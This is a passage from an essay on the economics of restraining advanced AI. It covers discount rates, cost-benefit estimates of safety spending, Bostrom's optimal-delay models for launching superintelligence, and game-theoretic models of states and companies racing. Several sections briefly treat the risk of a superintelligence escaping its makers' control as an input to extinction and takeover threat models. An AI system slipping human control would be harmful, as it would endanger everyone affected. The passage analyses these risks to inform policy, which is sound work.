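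| 31–75 | 3.0% | 1.286% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 1.071% | 2.25% | 0.75% |

In September 2026 the Treasury announced that it would cut the headline discount rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent, Parashuraman reported for Reuters. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, says the cut has already been made.

Since 2018, HM Treasury has also limited its present-value calculations to 125 years. Under the February rates, an extra pound in the final year counts for less than 3 pence, and a life saved then counts for about a fifth of a life saved now. The total excludes any money or lives saved after that, so for remote generations the cut-off matters more than a half-point change in the discount rate.

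In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's 2003 guidance tells agencies to discount future costs and benefits at both 3 and 7 per cent. The 7 per cent rate is an estimate of the average return on private capital before tax. At that rate, a constant yearly benefit that lasts forever is worth only about 14 times its yearly amount today. The guidance also allows agencies to add a calculation at a lower rate when a regulation has important effects on later generations. A 2023 revision lowered the main rate to 2 per cent, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to restore the 2003 version.

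A government would be misusing its standard discount rate if it applied it to restraint on advanced AI. Freeman and Groom recommend their 3 per cent rate for smaller and simpler projects. For projects that might change the growth rate of the whole economy, or that have effects beyond 125 years, they want officials to analyse the consequences for welfare directly. They also think standard discounting handles irreversible losses poorly, and they prefer "real options" methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open. They make this last point about the environment, but it also applies to AI, because a government that holds a system back can usually allow it later, whereas extinction is irreversible.

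### Whether a greater danger weakens the reason to prevent it

People who reject pure time preference still have a reason to give later years less weight, because humanity may be extinct by then. Growiec and Prettner derive a paradox from this. The more dangerous people believe the world to be, the more impatient they should become, and the less reason they have to invest in making it safer.

The model begins with one selfish person. Each year humanity dies out with probability M, and if it survives, this person dies with probability m. Because the person is selfish, it makes no difference to them whether they die alone or along with everyone else, so only their overall chance of surviving the year, (1 − M)(1 − m), matters. They therefore give each year's well-being that fraction of the weight of the year before.

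Growiec and Prettner then suppose that people care about their descendants as much as about themselves. In a constant population a birth makes up for every death, and the well-being that a dead person would have enjoyed goes to a descendant instead. Individual mortality then drops out of the calculation. Extinction remains, because it leaves no descendants, and the yearly discount factor becomes 1 − M. If well-being is the same every year, the expected future, counted in years of the present, is

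1 + (1 − M) + (1 − M)² + … = 1/M.

With M at 0.1 per cent, this comes to 1,000 years. If people raise their estimate of M to 1 per cent, it falls to 100 years. In an evolutionary variant, where a child carries only about half of a parent's genes, individual mortality matters again, but the risk of extinction still counts in full.

An investment might cost 1 unit now and return 1.2 units in fifty years. If M is 0.1 per cent, the expected value of that return is 1.14 units, so the investment is worthwhile, but if M is 1 per cent, the expected value is only 0.73 units and the investment is not worthwhile. A society that learned it faced the greater danger would rationally give up some of its long-term projects.

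Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for a measure that people believe would lower M. This exception is very wide for AI, because the whole purpose of restraint is to lower M. Suppose advanced AI has raised M from 0.1 to 1 per cent. A treaty that reversed this increase would lengthen the expected future from 100 years to 1,000, but this gain is possible only because AI raised M.

The same holds for weaker measures. Suppose people can lower the risk permanently from M to M′ by giving up a share x of their well-being in every future year. Their expected future changes from 1/M to (1 − x)/M′, so they gain whenever

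x < 1 − M′/M.

Removing a tenth of the risk is therefore worth up to a tenth of all well-being, whether the risk starts at 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. When both the cost and the reduction are proportional, recognising a greater danger does not weaken the incentive to reduce it.

Some of the paradox remains if the measure removes a fixed number of percentage points. A permanent cut of 0.1 points adds 500 years to the expected future if M starts at 0.2 per cent, but only 11 years if M starts at 1 per cent. Saving humanity from one danger is worth less if another is likely to end it soon afterwards, so the value of restraint depends heavily on how safe the world will be later. Suppose restraint lowers the chance of extinction over the next decade by one percentage point. If the yearly risk after that is 1 per cent, the gain is worth about one year of the present. If the later risk is only 0.1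 per cent, the gain is worth about ten years.

The exception also depends on what other countries do. A country that restrains its own companies while other countries don't may hardly change M, which leaves its citizens with the shorter expected future and little prospect of lengthening it. An agreement covering all the leading developers could lower M much more. Growiec and Prettner suggest international coordination on AI safety as one way to counter the problem. Their argument is purely theoretical, and they offer no evidence that learning about extinction risk makes people less patient.

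The risk of a disaster that people expect to survive lowers the discount rate. Freeman and Groom take half a percentage point off the British rate to allow for rare economic disasters, because the prospect of a severe slump gives people a reason to save for it. A country that feared an AI disaster short of extinction would therefore have reason to value the future more highly, whereas fear of extinction would be a reason to value it less.

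### Present bias

Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, yet would choose £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30, although the extra wait is one day in both cases. When the thirtieth day comes, they will want to switch to the smaller sum. Economists call this present bias, and a constant discount rate cannot produce it, however high the rate is. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that a discount rate that starts high and then falls probably describes human choices better than a constant one, but they don't include this in their model.

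Present bias does not justify giving future people less weight. People often regret the choices it leads them to make, and it gives extra weight to the immediate present, not to this century over the next. Official discount rates fall for a different reason. The Treasury's standard rate stays the same for thirty years and then drops because the distant future is uncertain, whereas present bias can change a choice within a day.

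Someone who believes that later lives count for less needs a moral argument for restraint, whereas a government that already favours restraint but keeps putting it off until next year needs a commitment that is hard to escape. Experiments on individuals can't establish whether governments delay out of impatience, since elections or rivals may be the cause instead.

### Comparisons that hold at any discount rate

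Some choices about AI come out the same whatever the discount rate. Ord noticed that pure time preference cancels out of Charles Jones's main model of AI's benefits and dangers, and he worked out when this happens more generally. Let V be the discounted value of the whole future without advanced AI. Suppose that humanity would survive the introduction of AI with probability s, and that AI would then multiply well-being at every later date by k. The expected value of developing it is s × k × V, compared with V for never developing it. Development is therefore better whenever

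s > 1/k.

V cancels out, and so do the discount rate, the size of the future population and the risk of extinction in later periods. This holds only if AI does not change that population or that later risk.

Under the formula, a risk of extinction of up to 50 per cent is worth accepting if AI would double well-being for ever. If AI would make life ten times better, the limit rises to 90 per cent, which Ord finds "a little disconcerting". The formula compares immediate development only with a permanent ban, but most people who worry about AI risk want slower and more careful development. Ord points out that someone dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but that this would still be a bad deal if a shop nearby sold one for a dollar. The formula also treats extinction purely as a loss of expected well-being, so anyone who thinks it wrong to gamble with other people's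 lives has a reason to reject these limits.

The discount rate matters again when restraint means delay. Suppose that AI would double well-being as soon as it arrived, that introducing it now carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and that waiting ten years would lower the risk. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, waiting is better if it brings the risk below about 9.6 per cent. At 1 per cent, the risk has to fall below about 5.8 per cent. At 3 per cent, waiting is not worthwhile even if it removes the risk completely, because the loss of ten years of benefits outweighs the gain in safety. But if AI would raise well-being by only a fifth, removing the risk would justify the wait even at 3 per cent.

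## How much restraint the interests of living people support

An AI catastrophe would kill people alive now, so they have reason to prevent it whatever they think about later generations. But many of them will die of diseases that advanced AI might cure, so they would lose by waiting for it. Their interests can therefore support a large safety budget and still count against a long delay.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

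Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they regulate roads or pollution. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies the same method to global catastrophes, which it defines as events that kill at least 5 billion people. It uses Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. On these estimates, the average American has roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

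Shulman and Thornley propose a decade of measures that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion. The measures include prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They assume that the whole set would lower the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they calculate the benefit in four steps:

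1. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so the measures lower each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a statistical life, the sum people would pay between them to prevent one expected death, is $7 million. The lives are then worth $1.27 trillion.
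4. At a discount rate of 7 per cent over ten years, this comes to $646 billion today.

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share alone is worth about $517 billion, more than the cost. These figures are cautious. The benefits are over 20 times the cost with the department's main value of $11.8 million per life, a 3 per cent discount rate and a 0.5-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

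The reduction in risk is Shulman and Thornley's judgement, not a measurement. They defend it by imagining many worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. For living Americans, the measures would break even at a reduction of about 0.08 percentage points. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the calculation mainly supports spending on biological threats. But the AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by only 0.002 points, or two chances in 100,000. That work consists of research and policy work and includes no delay to AI development.

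Shulman and Thornley also imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by the same 0.1 points. It would be too expensive for the United States alone, which would gain only $646 billion, but worthwhile for a coalition that shared the cost. If the other members also gained $646 billion between them, an equal split would leave each side $146 billion better off. Living people can therefore have a reason to want international cooperation even if they give no weight to later generations.

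### Jones's estimate of the right safety budget

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

In his model, a selfish person divides income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity either dies out, with probability R(x), or survives. The best budget satisfies the first-order condition

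u′(c) = −R′(x) × βV.

The left side is the well-being the person loses by consuming one dollar less. On the right, −R′(x) is the fall in the risk that this dollar buys, V is the value of the life still to come, and β is the discount on it. If the right side is larger, the person should spend more on safety. Jones rearranges the condition to give the share of income, s, that should go to safety:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

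Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so an American life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption, which was $56,000 in 2023. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

That is a rough lower bound. In the full baseline case, the risk is again 1 per cent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. The table shows how his answer changes with the assumptions.

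| Case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Future people count as one more present population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The baseline gives future people no weight. In the last row, Jones adds a future population as large as the present one and values each newborn's life at twice the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life. This triples the value at stake.

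Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2 per cent. On average, the best budget for a selfish person was 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs, but zero in 33.1 per cent of them, because the risk was very small or money did little to lower it.

The baseline result looks too high by Jones's own figures. He calculates that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, or about 12 per cent of GDP per person each year for ten years. Yet in the baseline people pay 15.8 per cent a year over the same period to remove only a third of that risk. This appears to be because the model includes the full effect of ten years' spending on the risk but compares the cost with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which makes safety look about ten times too cheap.

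Without the mismatch, spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, a reduction worth $25,000. Even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety, so the baseline would support no spending. The other results in the table and the simulations appear to share this problem. But if the risk is 5 per cent, the survey median, the first dollar would buy about two dollars' worth of safety.

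How much spending is justified depends largely on how far it would lower the risk. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion is about 1.4 per cent of one year's American GDP. On Jones's baseline assumptions, that sum would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley assume. Their optimism about the first cheap measures seems reasonable, since governments spend so little on this work, but it would not justify a budget of several per cent of GDP.

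The economist Danial Lashkari raises other doubts in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* He finds the comparison with Covid thought-provoking, but notes that the pandemic's deaths and costs were much clearer than those of an AI catastrophe. He also questions the survey estimates of the risk, which could reflect overconfidence or the wording of the questions. For scale, he puts American spending on climate measures at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP.

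Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Jones's model values it that way, so it leaves out any further loss that living people would see in the end of humanity. It also leaves out catastrophes that people survive, such as a permanent concentration of power. A person who cares about either has reason to pay more than the model implies.

The question Lashkari raises that matters most for restraint is whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development. In Jones's model, development is given, so people buy safety with money and lose none of AI's benefits. But most of the safety proposals Lashkari considers would also affect development. A rule that forbids releasing a system until it passes a test, for example, costs little money but may delay the system's benefits by years. For such a rule, the value of the delayed benefits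 matters more than the size of the budget.

### What living people might risk for AI's benefits

Jones studied those benefits in an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the paper's simplest model, people choose how long to use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of killing everyone. According to Lashkari's account of the solution, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. At present a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption.

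The ratio rises as people grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while staying alive matters as much as before. How fast it rises depends on μ from the Ramsey formula. With μ at 1, people would use the AI for 40 years and accept a total risk of about 33 per cent. With μ at 2, extra consumption loses value faster, so they would stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent.

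Longer lives change this result, because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones calls it a surprising finding that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. Suppose a person has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year and discounts future well-being by another 1 per cent a year. The rest of their life is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of present well-being. If AI halved their yearly chance of dying, it would be worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. They would break even at a 25 per cent risk of immediate death, which is about the same as the result in one of the cases in *The AI Dilemma*.

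Bostrom takes this reasoning much further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of existing people, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some great medical advance everyone now alive will die within a few decades or so. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch gives a longer expected life than never launching whenever

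(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Like Ord's formula for the risk worth accepting, these limits apply only to a choice between now and never. They also assume that people value a thousand extra years of life a thousand times as much as one. But Bostrom says few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once.

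### How long a delay living people should want

Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait if safety work lowers the risk every year. If people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5 per cent of them die in each year of waiting. Waiting another year is worthwhile roughly as long as it lowers the launch risk by more than a person's chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded.

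Suppose the launch risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its level each year. Waiting one year lowers it by 2 percentage points, but a person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in that time. Multiplying this by the 80 per cent chance that an immediate launch would have worked gives a loss of 2 points. The gain and the loss almost cancel, so the best delay is only eight months. At a launch risk of 50 per cent, the first year of waiting gains 5 points and loses only 1.25, so a much longer delay is worthwhile. The table lists some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculated without discounting.

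| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of its level | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety work makes slow but useful progress. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and if it is very slow, people die during the delay while the risk hardly falls.

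Discounting can make the best delay much longer. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and progress is 1 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 per cent raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. Most of the benefit in this model is years of life in later centuries, which matter little to an impatient person, while a failed launch would kill them soon. But if life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the best choice in the same case would again be to launch at once, because an impatient person wants the better life soon.

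The best delay also depends heavily on the assumption of 1,400-year lives. If AI would raise remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about 11 years, rather than eight months, in the example with a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year. Living people who expect AI to bring good medicine but not an end to ageing therefore have a selfish reason to support quite a long delay.

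The best delay also varies from person to person. By the same formula, with 1,400-year lives, someone who expects to live another 60 years would want to wait about four years, while someone with ten years left would want no delay. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay. He acknowledges that many old people would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but expects young people's concern for their parents and grandparents to roughly offset this.

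Bostrom's more detailed models favour a pause late in development. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system and can test it directly. In one case, the system already exists, and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first few months, 25 per cent for the following year and more slowly after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent. Getting to the finished system early can also be worthwhile, so he sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". These rates of progress are assumptions, and if safety work went more slowly at that stage, there would be less reason to reach it quickly.

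In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not imply any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could push development into secret or military projects. Both can appeal to the interests of living people because what serves those interests depends heavily on the size of the risk and on what AI would do for medicine.

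Even a short pause may require an agreement among developers. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to stop and use up its lead, since this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, so a developer that wanted to pause for 1.3 years would lose its lead well before the pause ended. An agreement among rivals to pause for a year or two can therefore serve the interests of living people, even if a pause of several decades would go against them.

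### What concern for future people adds

Bostrom had reached a very different result in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he took the impersonal view and counted everyone who might live later as well as people alive now. He argued that even very long delays in technology can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose.

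The two papers are compatible because they address different moral questions. A living person who waits may die before the benefits arrive, whereas humanity can wait as long as it survives. In the example where launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, suppose humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 per cent. Someone who wanted only to give humanity the best chance of surviving would wait about 29 years, until the launch risk was just under 1 per cent. Living people would do best to launch after eight months, at a risk of about 19 per cent. At a mortality rate of 2.5 per cent a year, about half of them would die during the 29-year wait.

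Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors should accept greater risks. He concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because a technique that made a launch somewhat safer could lead selfish actors to go ahead when they would otherwise have waited.

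Concern for future people makes less difference to spending. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much as one that treats the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. The best measures are cheap enough that their benefits to living people exceed their cost, and further measures add less because they overlap with the earlier ones. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the overall risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only a further quarter of a point.

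Refuges are an exception. They would shelter a small group who could rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe, so they would do little for most people alive today but might save the long-term future. Shulman and Thornley would let governments pay for refuges to the extent that citizens want to contribute for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which they think would be enough to build extensive refuges.

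The argument that the two policies have similar effects is persuasive for spending, but not for delay. Another year of delay does not become less harmful once governments have funded the best research, because living people continue to die while they wait. If AI could greatly extend life and its risk is moderate, living people's interests may support a pause of months or a few years, but the case for waiting decades depends on the interests of future people.

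### Why democracies might reject strong longtermist policy

Shulman and Thornley doubt that democratic governments could act on that longer-term case. Like the total view, a strong longtermist policy could require almost any sacrifice from the living for a tiny reduction in existential risk. In their examples, governments could build permanently isolated colonies, or pay researchers to abandon even slightly dangerous technologies. They might raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people of cures for diseases.

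Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. They think a government that tried would lose the support of most of its citizens, and they also see moral objections to imposing a policy that most people reject. In their view, longtermists should openly commit to cost-benefit analysis that includes what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If people suspected that longtermists would use power to place heavy burdens on them, they might reject even measures that would benefit everyone.

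This prediction about voters may underestimate how easily public attitudes can change. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 per cent of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But respondents did not have to give anything up to agree that extinction is uniquely bad, and their answers don't show how many years of medical progress people would forgo to make it less likely.

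The argument is strongest against policies that demand extreme and visible sacrifices. It gives much less reason to expect voters to reject a pause of a year or two, which could also serve their own interests. Voters who care about their grandchildren or about humanity's survival may accept a somewhat longer delay too. A government that proposed one would have to persuade voters that the extra safety was worth the wait, even though some of them would not live to see the benefits.

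## Why states and companies may race even when each prefers joint restraint

A pause of a year or two could benefit people alive today in every country developing advanced AI, yet each government might still refuse. What a government gains by holding back depends on whether its rivals hold back too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when rivals will race against their common interest. Quite small differences in the assumed risk can determine whether they race.

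### A two-state illustration

This game is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Two equally capable states each choose to race towards advanced AI or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one races alone, it gains an advantage W and the state left behind loses F. The lone race also creates a probability p of a catastrophe that costs each state L. If both race, neither gets ahead, but their haste raises the probability to q. The payoffs are:

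- W − pL for a state that races alone
- −F − pL for the state left behind
- −qL for each state if both race.

A state that expects its rival to hold back does better by racing if W > pL. A state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too if F > (q − p)L. Only the added risk, q − p, matters in the second case, because the state faces the risk p from its rival even if it holds back. In the table, W and F are both 10.

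| L | p | q | Lone racer | Left behind | Both race | Best choice for each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 10% | 5 | −15 | −10 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 100 | 12% | 18% | −2 | −22 | −18 | Do what the rival does |
| 100 | 15% | 30% | −5 | −25 | −30 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |
| 1,000 | 5% | 10% | −40 | −60 | −100 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

With L at 100 and risks of 5 and 10 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing brings a state 5 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −10 instead of −15 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get −10, though both would prefer the 0 that joint restraint brings. Each state would gain by breaking a promise to hold back even if it were certain that the other would keep its promise, so trust doesn't solve the problem.

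At 12 and 18 per cent, the states are in an assurance game. Racing alone is now worse than joint restraint, so each state will hold back if it is sure enough that the other will. If r is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected value of holding back is −22(1 − r) and that of racing is −2r − 18(1 − r). Holding back is better when r is above two-thirds. If each state is only 60 per cent sure that the other will hold back, both will therefore race, even though neither would want to race alone.

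If the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent when one state races and 30 per cent when both do, each state holds back without any agreement. This changes if racing is fairly safe when one state does it but very dangerous when both do. At 5 and 20 per cent, each state wants to race if its rival holds back and to hold back if its rival races. Game theorists call this "chicken", and each side has a reason to convince the other that it will race regardless.

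Safety research can make the outcome of the game worse. When the risk of catastrophe is 12 per cent if one state races and 18 per cent if both do, two states that trust each other hold back and run no risk. If researchers then reduce those risks to 5 and 10 per cent, both states race and run a 10 per cent risk. Binder's warning about safety techniques applies here too.

Companies play a similar game for profit and market share, but they have more reason to treat L as small. A company's owners can lose no more money than they invested, however many people its product harms. A global catastrophe would kill the owners and managers along with everyone else, but the company's accounts include none of those deaths. However, a government can change a company's payoffs by law, while no authority can do the same to the most powerful states.

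### What concern for future people does to the game

The last row of the table has the same risks as the prisoner's dilemma, but L is ten times larger, as it might be for a state that counted the people who would never be born if a catastrophe happened. A state that races alone now loses 40. If its rival races, it loses 100 by joining and 60 by holding back. Restraint is therefore best for each state, whatever its rival does.

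States that gave future people this much weight would therefore have less need of an institution, which makes the case for global institutions less direct than it appears. The interests of future people may explain why restraint matters so much, but states fall short of it in this game only because they give those interests too little weight.

Discounting can bring the dilemma back. Let L be the value of humanity's whole future, measured in years of present well-being, and let W and F each be worth ten such years and arrive soon. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, an endless future is worth 1,000 years and both states hold back. At 1 per cent, it is worth 100 years and both race. Their choice changes at L = 200, which corresponds to a rate of 0.5 per cent. That is the median rate of pure time preference in Drupp's survey of economists, so reasonable people could disagree about which game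 the states are in.

This assumes that the prize is small or brief compared with the loss. A government that expects the winner to shape the world forever will count future people in both the prize and the loss. If W, F and L all become ten times larger, the best choices stay the same, so the dilemma remains. A democracy that fears a permanent AI dictatorship might set F very high for the sake of later generations, and therefore race.

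It also matters whether both states count future people. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if one state races and 10 per cent if both do. If only one state counts future people, it holds back while its rival races. This halves the risk, but the more far-sighted state falls behind.

### How rivalry reduces safety

Developers can also choose how careful to be while they race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented an early model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, and much of the later work builds on it. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and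 a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

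s = μ/(e × n).

At that level of safety, no team gains by changing its own. If the formula gives a number above 1, every team chooses complete safety. The next table shows the results of this formula and of the corresponding one for teams that know each other's capabilities, both with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster, capabilities unknown | Risk of disaster, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
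| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Extra teams and greater enmity make a disaster more likely in every comparison here. Letting teams see each other's progress also raises the risk on average, though this is less obvious because a team that sees it has a large lead can be careful. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. The risk falls when μ is higher, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

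Enmity (e) in this model is how bad losing the race is for a team, relative to a disaster. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0.5, it is half as bad. Counting harm to future people makes a disaster worse, which lowers e and leads the teams to choose more safety, much as a higher L leads to restraint in the two-state game.

### When a catastrophe would be worse than losing

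In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model how much worse than losing a catastrophe would have to be for two states to stop racing. Each state can either race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, or pause to make development safe. A pause is temporary, so if both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, but safely. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat in a winner-takes-all contest is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs each state C.

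For two equally capable states that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If losing is only 70 per cent as bad, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If states are twice as uncertain about what superintelligence requires, which makes the winner much harder to predict, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

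Unequal rivals behave differently. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the weaker state races, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Above 3.6 both pause, whereas equal rivals who do not trust each other pause only if they fear catastrophe much more.

The model supports the conclusion that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, but it doesn't establish that one would do so now. The 15 per cent risk is an assumption based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, opinion polls and new safety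 institutes. This is evidence of concern, but a government can greatly fear a catastrophe and still fear losing to a rival more.

People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and find that they also make a race extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack data centres before the developers finished. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even under control, it would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country.

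Because these dangers reduce the value of winning, Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. Their example gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state left behind gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11 per cent. The threshold in the two-state game above was two-thirds, and the difference comes entirely from the chosen payoffs. The lower threshold explains why Katzke and Futerman think that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still be enough.

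They also describe how a state that cares only about its survival might race. In their example, American leaders believe there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If these leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, they race, because building carries the lower risk.

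That answer can change if extinction is worse than domination. Suppose it is k times as bad, and China also has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of any superintelligence it builds. Racing then has an expected harm of 0.1k, while holding back has an expected harm of 0.2 × (0.1k + 0.9), so holding back is better if k is above 2.25. People who care about later generations would probably put k much higher than that, unless they expected the domination to be permanent. The physicist Arthur Compton said of the first atomic test that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

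Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also argue against racing, without a formal model. They warn that a state that races risks losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of its own AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack first, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centres over apparently harmless research. They think an attack would become more likely if a country's AI systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly.

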